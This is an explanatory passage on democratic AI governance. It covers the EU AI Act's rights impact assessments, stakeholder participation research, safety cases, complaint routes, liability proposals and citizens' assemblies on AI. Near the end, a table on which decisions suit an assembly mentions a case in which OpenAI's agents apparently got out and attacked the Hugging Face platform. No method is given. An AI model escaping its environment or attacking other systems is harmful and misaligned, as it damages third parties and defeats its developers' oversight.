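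An impact assessment can almost entirely miss the harm to affected people. In 2018 Facebook commissioned the consultancy BSR to study its role in the violence in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled. BSR interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar, but according to Moss and colleagues its report described effects on abstract rights such as privacy and security and never used the word "refugee". Facebook was also free to choose which recommendations to follow. Moss and colleagues argue that organisations should be accountable to someone outside them who has the power to demand changes.

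They add that a system such as face recognition can cause harm even when it works as designed, so an assessment that checks only for errors may miss the main objection to it.

Courts can give an impact assessment some force. In 2020 a US judge ruled that the government should have studied the Dakota Access oil pipeline more fully, and ordered the pipeline to shut down. An appeals court agreed about the study but let the oil keep flowing. US environmental law requires agencies to examine harm but doesn't require them to avoid it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), an early proposal for AI by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, proposed a public comment period and a separate period for people to challenge an agency's assessment.

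### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires an assessment before the first use of many high-risk systems. The requirement applies to public bodies, to companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

| Step | What Article 27 requires |
|---|---|
| Describe the system | The process it will serve, and how long and how often the organisation will use it |
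| Find who is affected | The categories of people and groups it is likely to affect |
| Consult them | Nothing |
| Record the harms | The specific risks to those groups, and the arrangements for human oversight |
| Change or abandon the plan | Measures to take if harm occurs, including a way to complain, but no duty to abandon the system |
| Publish | A report of the results to the supervising authority |

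Public authorities also have to enter a summary in an EU database. Recital 96 of the Act suggests that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate, but the Act does not require this, so a welfare office could comply fully without speaking to any claimants.

Most organisations do not have to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers the rights assessment, and also the duty to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace (summarised in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*). For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August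 2028.

In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other civil-society organisations point out that systems already on the market by December 2027 may escape the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them, and that public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell before the deadline. Under the original dates, a welfare office that started using a new system in January 2027 would have had to assess it first. It may now have until August 2030. By then, at the invented error rate, the office would have wrongly refused more than 7,000 claims.

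The final text kept the rights assessment despite pressure from industry to remove it. But organisations may now meet some of its requirements by quoting the assessment they already make under data protection law, which could avoid duplication. EDRi worries that data protection assessments tend in practice to concentrate on data security, while automation itself can harm a claimant even if the files are stored securely. The Omnibus also cut the information that suppliers must publish when they declare that a system in a high-risk area is not high-risk. They no longer have to publish their reasons, which affected people would need to dispute the claim.

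### Whom companies consult

Voluntary guidelines set a much higher standard for participation than Article 27 does, and companies mostly do not follow them. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UN bodies and Amnesty International. They then surveyed 130 people who work on commercial AI and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to share power over decisions. Only 11 per cent of the practitioners said they involved people to give those affected some agency, while 58 per cent wanted to understand stakeholders' needs and 48 per cent wanted a more usable product.

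The gap between who was affected and who was involved was widest for people who were not customers. About 28 per cent of practitioners said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public. For affected people who did not use the system, the figures were 32 and 11 per cent. Companies usually brought in outsiders to try a prototype or test how easy it was to use, after managers had decided what the system was for. None of the ten interviewees had decided a system's purpose together with users or other affected people, and eight said outsiders' input could conflict with the company's commercial interests.

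The sample is not a reliable cross-section of the industry. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Prolific could not filter for AI practitioners, so they relied on screening questions. They found no significant evidence that companies involved a group more often when they expected to affect it, but the test could easily have missed a real difference, because 4 per cent of 130 is only about five people. The interviewees had volunteered and probably cared more about participation than most of their colleagues, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

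More consultation would not necessarily help, because companies can use people's involvement to make a product look legitimate. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They also treat much participation as work, since people who label images or correct a chatbot's answers improve a product, often for little or no pay and without any say over the product. They want organisations to recognise this work, keep consultation specific to a setting and build lasting relationships with the people involved. They also propose a shared database of failed participation projects.

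*Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, recounts how large American firms took up participatory design for office software in the 1970s and 1980s. Involving users cut costs and improved the products, but was very unlikely to give the users any power. Paying participants would address the complaint that their work is unpaid, but a paid consultation can still be a public-relations exercise. Outsiders could more easily tell whether it was one if the organisation published what participants had asked for and what it had changed.

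### The power to refuse

Some workers can bargain over the technology their employers use, not just comment on it. A German employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. In the United States, the Writers Guild of America won limits on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under the resulting contract, Hollywood studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them when material they received was AI-generated.

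Both arrangements depend on leverage that workers had before AI. The writers could stop production, and a statute protects German employees. Many of the people who label training data work through contractors, have no union, and cannot negotiate with an employer who could change the product.

Communities have also occasionally refused a system. In 2019, tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn stopped their landlord from installing face recognition at the entrance. The flats were rent-regulated, so the landlord needed a state agency's permission to change the entry system, and the tenants could take their objections to that agency. Benefits claimants have less leverage, because they can't strike or take their claim to a different welfare office.

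A legal veto held by claimants as a group could also leave those most at risk worse off than an enforceable rule against discrimination would. If the system paid most people faster but wrongly refused disabled claimants more often, a vote among all claimants would probably approve it.

### When nearly everyone is affected

A welfare office can at least identify its claimants, but a general-purpose model may affect almost anyone, in ways its developer cannot list in advance. Harini Suresh and colleagues argue in *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for every purpose, because participation depends on a concrete setting and such models are deliberately not tied to one.

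Suresh and colleagues suggest moving most participation to two other levels. At the "surface", people affected by one application would shape that application. At the "subfloor", between the surface and the model, people in a single field would agree on shared data, tests and rules. Their examples come from clinical care, financial services and journalism. In welfare, claimants' groups and caseworkers could agree on tests that any model must pass before an office uses it, so claimants would not have to repeat the same evidence to every office. Each office would then consult its own claimants about the details.

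This is a good answer for harms that arise in a known field but a poor one for catastrophic misuse, which rules for particular uses don't cover. Decisions about training and release also stay with the developer. Because those decisions affect nearly everyone, they are better suited to legislation or a process that represents the whole public than to consultation with particular groups.

### Impact assessments and safety cases

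At about the same stage, safety researchers ask for a safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues explain how a developer might write one for advanced AI. The developer would define the system and its setting, specify the outcomes it must not cause, and break the system into parts. The developer would then argue that neither the parts nor the whole could cause those outcomes, for example because the system lacks the ability or because controls would stop it. Anthropic's proposed risk reports would serve a similar purpose but put less emphasis on formal argument.

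| Content | Rights impact assessment | Safety case | Could they share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's known faults and safeguards | Helps an office predict errors | Helps a regulator judge severe risks | Yes |
| Monitoring and response | Complaints and corrected decisions | Security, shutdown and emergency plans | Partly |
| The setting | One organisation's rules, data and staff | Every use the developer allows or expects | No |
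| People at risk | Particular groups, who can be consulted | Often whole populations | No |
| Sensitive evidence | Mostly personal data | Sometimes methods useful to attackers | Only after redaction |

The developer could write the shared part once and pass it to every organisation that uses the model. If the developer's tests showed that the model misread handwritten letters, for instance, a welfare office would know to check claims that include them by hand. Article 27 already requires organisations to take account of the information the supplier has given them. But only the welfare office can find out how many claimants it wrongly refuses.

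Completely merging safety cases with impact assessments would be a mistake. A developer writes a safety case to persuade a reader that its system is acceptable, but an impact assessment should record objections even when the organisation cannot answer them. A developer writing a single document for both purposes could easily put claimants' objections in an appendix.

### Complaints after the harm

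Recital 170 of the AI Act confirms that, once a system is in use, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but this duty does not guarantee the complainant a decision or compensation. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, with exceptions that Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out. Many complaints about high-risk systems will fail until the delayed duties take effect, because the organisation will not yet have broken any rule.

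The public has an even weaker position on frontier models. *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, by PPC Land, describes three routes that the European Commission published in the summer of 2026 for reporting breaches to its AI Office. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Only companies that build products on a model may lodge a formal complaint about those duties. They must give their names, and the developer they depend on can obtain access to the file. A separate tool accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer. A member of the public who has no such connection and fears that a developer has ignored a catastrophic risk cannot use any of the three routes.

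People also cannot complain about a system they have never heard of. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 US government memorandum told federal agencies to notify people about AI, let them opt out, and offer human review and appeal. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and opting out.

Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish a duty on an agency from a right that a person can invoke. They read 49 documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but its framework expressly creates no enforceable right, so an agency that failed to notify someone would answer only to its superiors.

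### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

A consumer-protection agency can act before a victim discovers the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each 50-page subpoena covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

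The FTC is relying on its old power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company could be engaging in deception if it advertised safeguards that its own records showed were failing. Because unfairness covers likely injury, the agency can act before harm occurs.

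The FTC can use the same power against discriminatory products as well as security failures, so it can also help people whose complaints are closer to those of the ethics community. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, particularly in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and barred the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

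Consumers can complain to the FTC, but they cannot make it investigate, and they cannot sue under the same statute themselves. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling also made it harder for the agency to recover their money. Politics may also influence whom it pursues. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for its executives' testimony appeared to bear this out. Anthropic also said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in its models' design. If the design does change, officials will have caused that without giving users or affected people a formal part in the decision.

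### Lawsuits

Affected people can start a lawsuit themselves, and some have won. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used an automated system called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of the accusations that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found that 93 per cent were wrong. Claimants sued in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. The case took seven years even though the victims were identifiable, the records were clear and the defendant had money.

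Many people harmed by AI would find it hard to sue. A person who loses a few hundred dollars can rarely afford a lawyer unless thousands of others join the case. A new EU directive makes it easier to sue over defective software sold after 9 December 2026, because the victim need not prove that the maker was careless. But it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination or purely financial loss, so someone whose claim was wrongly refused could not use it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault by AI companies easier to prove.

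Some safety researchers want stronger liability for another reason, to make developers more careful before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for certain dangerous systems, so that developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved they were careless. Weil would also require liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine developers' precautions.

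Ordinary damages give a developer too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it and its insurers can pay. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and that the developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the developer and its insurers can expect to pay only $10 million. If the catastrophe kills everyone, the developer will pay nothing because nobody will be left to sue.

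Weil proposes making defendants pay for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In the example, a court would have to add $9.9 billion in punitive damages to the $100 million, because a 1 in 10 chance of paying $9.9 billion makes up the missing $990 million. By suing, people hurt in ordinary accidents could then help deter much larger ones, which would give the AI safety and AI ethics communities a shared interest in these lawsuits.

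The calculation of punitive damages depends on a probability that no court could estimate with confidence. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and here they would be 99 times the compensation. A small developer could not pay them and might go bankrupt. The catastrophe may also happen without a smaller accident first, in which case only a rule enforced beforehand could have prevented it.

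## Citizens' assemblies and large public deliberations

A decision to train a more powerful frontier model affects nearly everyone, but few people have time to study it. In a citizens' assembly, a small group chosen by lot (a method called sortition) studies the question on everyone's behalf. The OECD had counted almost 600 such assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from abortion to urban planning, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*.

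The idea has supporters in both the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works mainly on present harms, supports a campaign for assemblies on AI.

### How an assembly works

An assembly usually has about 50 to 150 members and three phases: learning, deliberation and decision, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. Beforehand, a sponsor such as a parliament sets the question, and organisers send out invitations.

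Suppose the invented country of 60 million people wants an assembly of 100 to consider how much risk from AI to accept. Organisers write to 20,000 randomly chosen people, 30 per cent of whom are very worried about AI. Of those who are very worried, 8 per cent volunteer, compared with 2 per cent of the other recipients. The organisers then draw 100 volunteers by lot, adjusting the draw to match the census on age, sex, region and education.

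| Stage | Very worried about AI | Everyone else | Share very worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 6,000 | 14,000 | 30% |
| Volunteered | 480 | 280 | 63% |
| Chosen | about 63 | about 37 | about 63% |

Self-selection can bias the sample when people decide whether to volunteer, for example if those worried about AI are more likely to sign up. Balancing the sample by age or education does not correct this if worried people are equally common in every age group and at every level of education. The organisers could also ask about opinions on the reply form and balance the sample by the answers, but they cannot correct for a trait they didn't measure.

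The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports how self-selection affected the make-up of a Swiss assembly on AI. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. 734 answered a survey, 177 said they could attend for four days, and 40 took part. University graduates made up 44 per cent of those who answered but 49 per cent of those willing to attend, while the share of people on the political right fell from 11 to 7 per cent. A weighted lottery then brought graduates down to 37.5 per cent of the assembly and raised the right's share to 8 per cent. The organisers could not correct for differences between the people who answered and the 6,266 who did not. They suspect that some who did not answer felt they knew too little about AI.

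In the learning phase, members question witnesses who disagree with one another. They then talk in small groups, usually with a facilitator who keeps confident speakers from dominating. Finally, they vote on recommendations. Some organisers publish only those that win a large majority, which is a sensible precaution in a small assembly. If 55 per cent of the whole population would support a measure after hearing the evidence, a majority in a randomly drawn assembly of 100 would oppose it about one time in seven. Tang has said that samples of 1,000 or 10,000 people tend to agree with each other, which is more plausible than it would be for assemblies of 100.

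What happens to an assembly's recommendations depends on the sponsor. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and 66 per cent voted for the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the 150-member Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

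### Assemblies on AI outside the companies

An influential public deliberation on AI took place in Taiwan in 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes of well-known people in online advertisements. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask how to handle these advertisements. Thousands of people volunteered, and organisers chose 447 who were representative of the population. They met online in groups of ten. According to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, an idea went forward only if a member convinced the other nine. Small language models then combined the ideas from about 45 groups, which Tang says would usually take human facilitators a week.

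The members proposed labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from scams they had failed to stop, and slowing internet traffic to platforms that did not comply. About 85 per cent supported the package. In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included liability for platforms. The assembly's vote did not bind legislators, and they might have passed a similar law without it. Tang, whose ministry was involved, is also a leading advocate of assemblies. Fraudulent advertisements were a relatively easy subject because stricter rules would benefit almost everyone except the scammers and the platforms.

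The state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia in Germany made a firmer commitment to its assembly. It promised that all its members would debate the recommendations before a committee examined them, though it could still reject every one. According to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*, organisers invited 5,000 residents aged 16 and over and chose 80, who met on eight days between April and June 2026 to discuss how digital technology and AI could help people live independently in old age.

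The parliament also wrote the question: how could AI "support a self-determined life into old age"? Members could discuss the limits of technology in care, but the wording assumed that AI would have a role. An assembly of care workers and patients might have begun by asking whether the money would be better spent on staff.

The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals in November 2025, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and long-term funding for research. No authority had promised to respond. In the earlier survey, 57 per cent of people trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. This trust may explain the proposal for research funding, though the AI research centre that organised and hosted the assembly may also have influenced it.

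Other parliaments have discussed the idea. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly in its first interim report on AI (Irish Legal News, *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*) and again in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a similar recommendation for a standing assembly.

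### Public input to companies' models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, asked about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements and added 1,127 of their own through Polis, a website that finds groups of people who vote alike. The researchers turned statements that had support across the groups into a constitution, a set of written principles used to train a model. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution.

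They then trained one model on each constitution. The models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's principles was less biased in a test covering nine social characteristics. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and a leading advocate of citizens' assemblies, takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. The experiment compared only two constitutions, so it does not show that another group of 1,000 people would write a better one than a company's staff. The participants also voted without discussing the statements with each other.

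Anthropic was not obliged to use the result, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Landemore writes that a small internal team wrote it with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also in 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. One team asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's answers to difficult personal questions, such as whether to have an abortion. The programme produced prototypes, and OpenAI had not committed to following what participants said. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it "never amounted to anything close to" what OpenAI could have done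 with its reach. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge its models' answers, and compared their judgements with the rules it had written for the models. The company kept the final decision, and changed some of the rules but declined to change others.

Meta has come closest to running an assembly. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team on a forum about harassment in virtual reality. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries took part in small online groups. In 2023 and 2024 Meta held two more forums, on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 participants, according to Landemore. Participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep users' data. Stanford's method is to survey people before and after they deliberate,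 to find out what they think once they are better informed, but Meta did not have to adopt those views.

Journalists had just revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children when Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, wrote *Let the Public Govern AI* (September 2025). Siu wrote that small groups frequently decide such rules "behind closed doors". Meta had by then held three forums, but people outside the company still could not see how it wrote its rules.

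| Trial | Who took part | What followed | Did anyone have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2024 | 447 people | An anti-fraud law with similar measures | No |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 people | 20 proposals | No |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2026 | 80 people | Recommendations to the state parliament | Parliament had to debate them |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model and one new principle for Claude | No |
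| OpenAI, 2023 | Ten funded teams and their participants | Prototypes | No |
| Meta, 2022–2024 | Nearly 6,500 people, then two smaller forums | Survey results for Meta | No |

*Earning a social license for transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes giving ordinary people more power over model constitutions. A representative council of 100 Americans would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. It would choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates, some submitted by frontier companies, but would not write any itself. Comparing finished texts is easier than drafting one, but this design would leave much of the power with the drafters, since the council could not choose a principle that no candidate had included. Government experts would probably play a large part in the briefing, so they too could influence the choice.

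### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore wants to go much further by having the public write a constitution for AI as a whole. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) placed random selection in a long tradition that includes Swiss open-air assemblies and Brazilian participatory budgeting. They favoured a global in-person assembly. Landemore still considers this the best method but fears it may take too long, so she proposes three tiers that would run at different speeds.

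In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask users what they want the technology to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Language models would combine the answers into a draft constitution within months. They could also identify where regions disagree, for example if Europeans put privacy first while Africans and Indians cared more about development and control over their own data.

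In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and could replace recommendations the models had drawn from the first round. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. Their conclusions would go to a global assembly, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier text. If time ran short, the world would at least have the first draft.

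Landemore supports the first tier mainly with evidence of how many people it could reach. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within one week. OpenAI, Google and Meta each report around a billion monthly users for their chatbots. But even if no one used more than one of these three chatbots, together they would reach only about a third of humanity. OpenAI and Google do not offer theirs in mainland China. Participants would also be self-selected twice, first by choosing to use a chatbot and then by choosing to answer its questions, and no lottery would follow to reduce this self-selection.

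Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and compares it to early democratic constitutions that men wrote without women. Later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. The comparison supports starting with an imperfect text, but in many countries the correction took more than a century.

No court would enforce the final constitution. Landemore expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which has gained influence over decades. Countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to computer chips, but no government has agreed to impose those penalties. Under the plan, companies would also begin a process that might restrict them, and the United Nations would then have to keep them from controlling it.

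### Slowing down as a stag hunt

A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang proposed a different job for an assembly. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to support an international slowdown, and the companies' own leaders say that AI may be moving too fast. Landemore and Tang asked why the companies continue to race. The companies fear each other, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other too. American companies and officials use the competition with China as their main argument against binding rules.

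Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but would do so only out of fear that someone else was about to leave. The stag stands for a pace of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead.

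The difference is easier to see with numbers. In this invented table, a higher number means a better result for the company choosing.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 2. The company should slow down if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Reassurance can therefore change its decision without a penalty or a world government. More competitors make this harder. If the company has four independent rivals and the benefit disappears when any of them races, it has to be about 90 per cent confident that each will slow down.

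If winning the race alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better for any value of *p*. The situation is then a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance will not help. Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on leaders believing that a temporary lead is worth less than a safe, shared pace. Some American officials don't appear to believe this. Austin quotes a Federal Trade Commission official: "We need to win this SI [Super Intelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning." President Trump had also threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. In the invented table, a penalty of more than 1 for slowing down would make racing the better choice even for a company that fully trusted its rivals.

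Landemore and Tang say that if leaders do prefer a shared slowdown, those leaders need a way to verify what others are doing and a witness whom every side believes. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do some of the verification. But the companies bring in the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which is unlikely to reassure a competitor, let alone the Chinese government. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that would represent the world's population and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

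Ordinary people chosen by lottery would have no stake in a particular company's success, which is a good reason to trust them more than evaluators hired by a company. But they could not inspect a model themselves, so they would depend on technical experts. Rival governments would have to trust both those experts and the lotteries in each other's countries. An assembly could more easily decide what evidence of a slowdown it would require, then report publicly whether evaluators from several countries had supplied it.

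Eight days before that article, Tang (2026) argued for an approach that relied more on rules in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*. Tang compared AI companies to makers of refrigerators that damaged the ozone layer, who changed their products only after the Montreal Protocol set a deadline. Signatories also restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that had not signed. The protocol therefore combined reassurance with some coercion, and a slowdown in AI might need both.

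In *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang (2026) compared AI tools to transport, from bicycles to rockets, and argued that not all AI should slow down. Translation and other tools known to be safe should keep improving quickly, using the computing power that would otherwise go into poorly understood systems. An assembly asked only "Should AI slow down?" could not express that view.

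### A global assembly with enforcement

One Project, an organisation that works on economic democracy, wants assemblies to have binding authority. Its *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a Global AI Assembly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Citizens drawn by lot would set goals for AI, decide which risks are unacceptable and determine how to share the wealth AI creates. A body of experts within the assembly, answerable to the citizens, would turn those decisions into technical standards. City and national assemblies would handle more local questions, such as where to build data centres.

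Existing governments would do most of the enforcement. They could restrict access to advanced chips, apply laws such as the EU AI Act, tax automation, or attach conditions to subsidies. One Project also wants the public to own enough shares in large AI companies to influence them from inside. This gives its plan much stronger enforcement than Landemore's. But the plan depends on the governments that control the chips obeying an assembly they could ignore, and One Project does not explain why they would obey it.

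One Project says the assembly could work without China because a few democratic countries control the supply of advanced chips. That is a reasonable way to enforce a rule on companies that need those chips. But it fits badly with Landemore and Tang's plan, because the Chinese government would hardly accept an assembly as an impartial witness if China's rivals enforced its decisions by withholding chips.

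One Project is also too optimistic about some precedents. It calls the French climate convention's recommendations binding, although the government dropped or weakened many of them. It cites a poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set rules for AI, but those supporters may not want the panels to make the final decisions.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to get international AI institutions to take account of both local community assemblies and global deliberation. The British nonprofit Connected by Data runs its interim secretariat, and supporters include the AI & Democracy Foundation and groups from India, Uganda and Latin America. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it began workshops on a guide for communities that want to hold their own assemblies.

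The campaign continues Connected by Data's earlier work with Iswe, a foundation helping to set up a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu were among the countries that backed the assembly's launch in September 2024. In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) wrote that the assembly would begin with climate change and planned to take up AI in early 2026. They noted that organisers had held many deliberations on AI but had seldom worked out how to influence the companies and governments that hold power. Their first recommendation was therefore to attach the assembly to an institution that could use its conclusions.

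The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* lists alternatives to a single global assembly, including holding separate dialogues around the world and adding AI to assemblies on other subjects. An assembly on health care that also discussed AI would cover fewer questions about frontier models, but it would probably cost less and would already have a sponsor.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

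Xiyue (2026) published *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with AI safety researchers. The post divides the work into four tasks, and the table applies this division to a case like the attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face.

| Task | Question in this case | Is an assembly suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting values | How much danger to other companies may a developer's tests create? | Yes |
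| Diagnosing an incident | How did the agents get out, and what did they change? | No |
| Choosing an emergency response | Which systems should officials switch off tonight? | Only by setting limits in advance |
| Reviewing conduct | Did the developer and the officials act acceptably? | Yes |

The clearest reason not to use assemblies for the second task or for emergency decisions is that they are slow. One Project says an assembly can produce a policy in weeks, and the members in North Rhine-Westphalia needed about ten. But the state parliament had passed a resolution on the assembly in January 2025, almost 17 months before the last meeting. Taiwan's assembly and law show that the whole process can be faster when a government is already eager to act, but no assembly could meet in time to stop an attack in progress.

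Xiyue suggests that an assembly could instead decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency. For instance, it might allow them to shut down a model for three days without a court order but require a public explanation afterwards. Officials could then act quickly within limits the public had helped set. Neither setting those limits nor later reviewing what officials did has to be done quickly.

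Secrecy rules out some tasks for an assembly and complicates others. Diagnosing an incident may require details of a security hole that would help attackers if a member leaked them. Members setting values mostly need to know how likely an attack is and what damage it could do, and experts can explain both without describing the method. Reviewing a company's conduct is harder, because the company could defend itself with evidence that members aren't allowed to see. American courts face a similar problem in trials that involve state secrets, where a judge can let prosecutors use an unclassified summary instead of the original evidence. An assembly could use such summaries too, if someone independent of the company checked them.

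A company that convenes its own assembly can also influence the result without interfering in the vote, by choosing the question and the witnesses and deciding whether to publish the conclusions. This matters most for setting values and reviewing conduct, the tasks that otherwise suit assemblies best. Meta could hold a useful forum on how chatbots should treat users, but few people would trust a forum it convened to judge its own conduct. Landemore's first tier has this weakness too, because the companies would own the chatbots that ask the questions and the models that summarise the answers. One remedy would be a central fund like the one that paid pollution auditors in Gujarat. Companies would pay into it, and an independent secretariat would choose the organisers, the question and the witnesses.

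AI can also distort the opinions it summarises. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of answers from 25 frontier models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or more individualistic than those of any society surveyed. The models also tended to reduce the range of moral views. If 5 per cent of 100 million participants held an unusual opinion, a short summary could omit it, and none of those five million people could easily prove the omission.

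Landemore suggests using several models and recording where they disagree, although a few companies would still control all of them. Organisers could also ask people to check the summary against a random sample of the original answers. The problem is much smaller in groups like Taiwan's, where ten people can read a summary of their own discussion and correct it. In a large British experiment published in 2024, participants preferred group statements written by an AI system to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time. That is encouraging for small groups, but it is little evidence of how well AI would summarise the views of a billion people who cannot respond to the draft.

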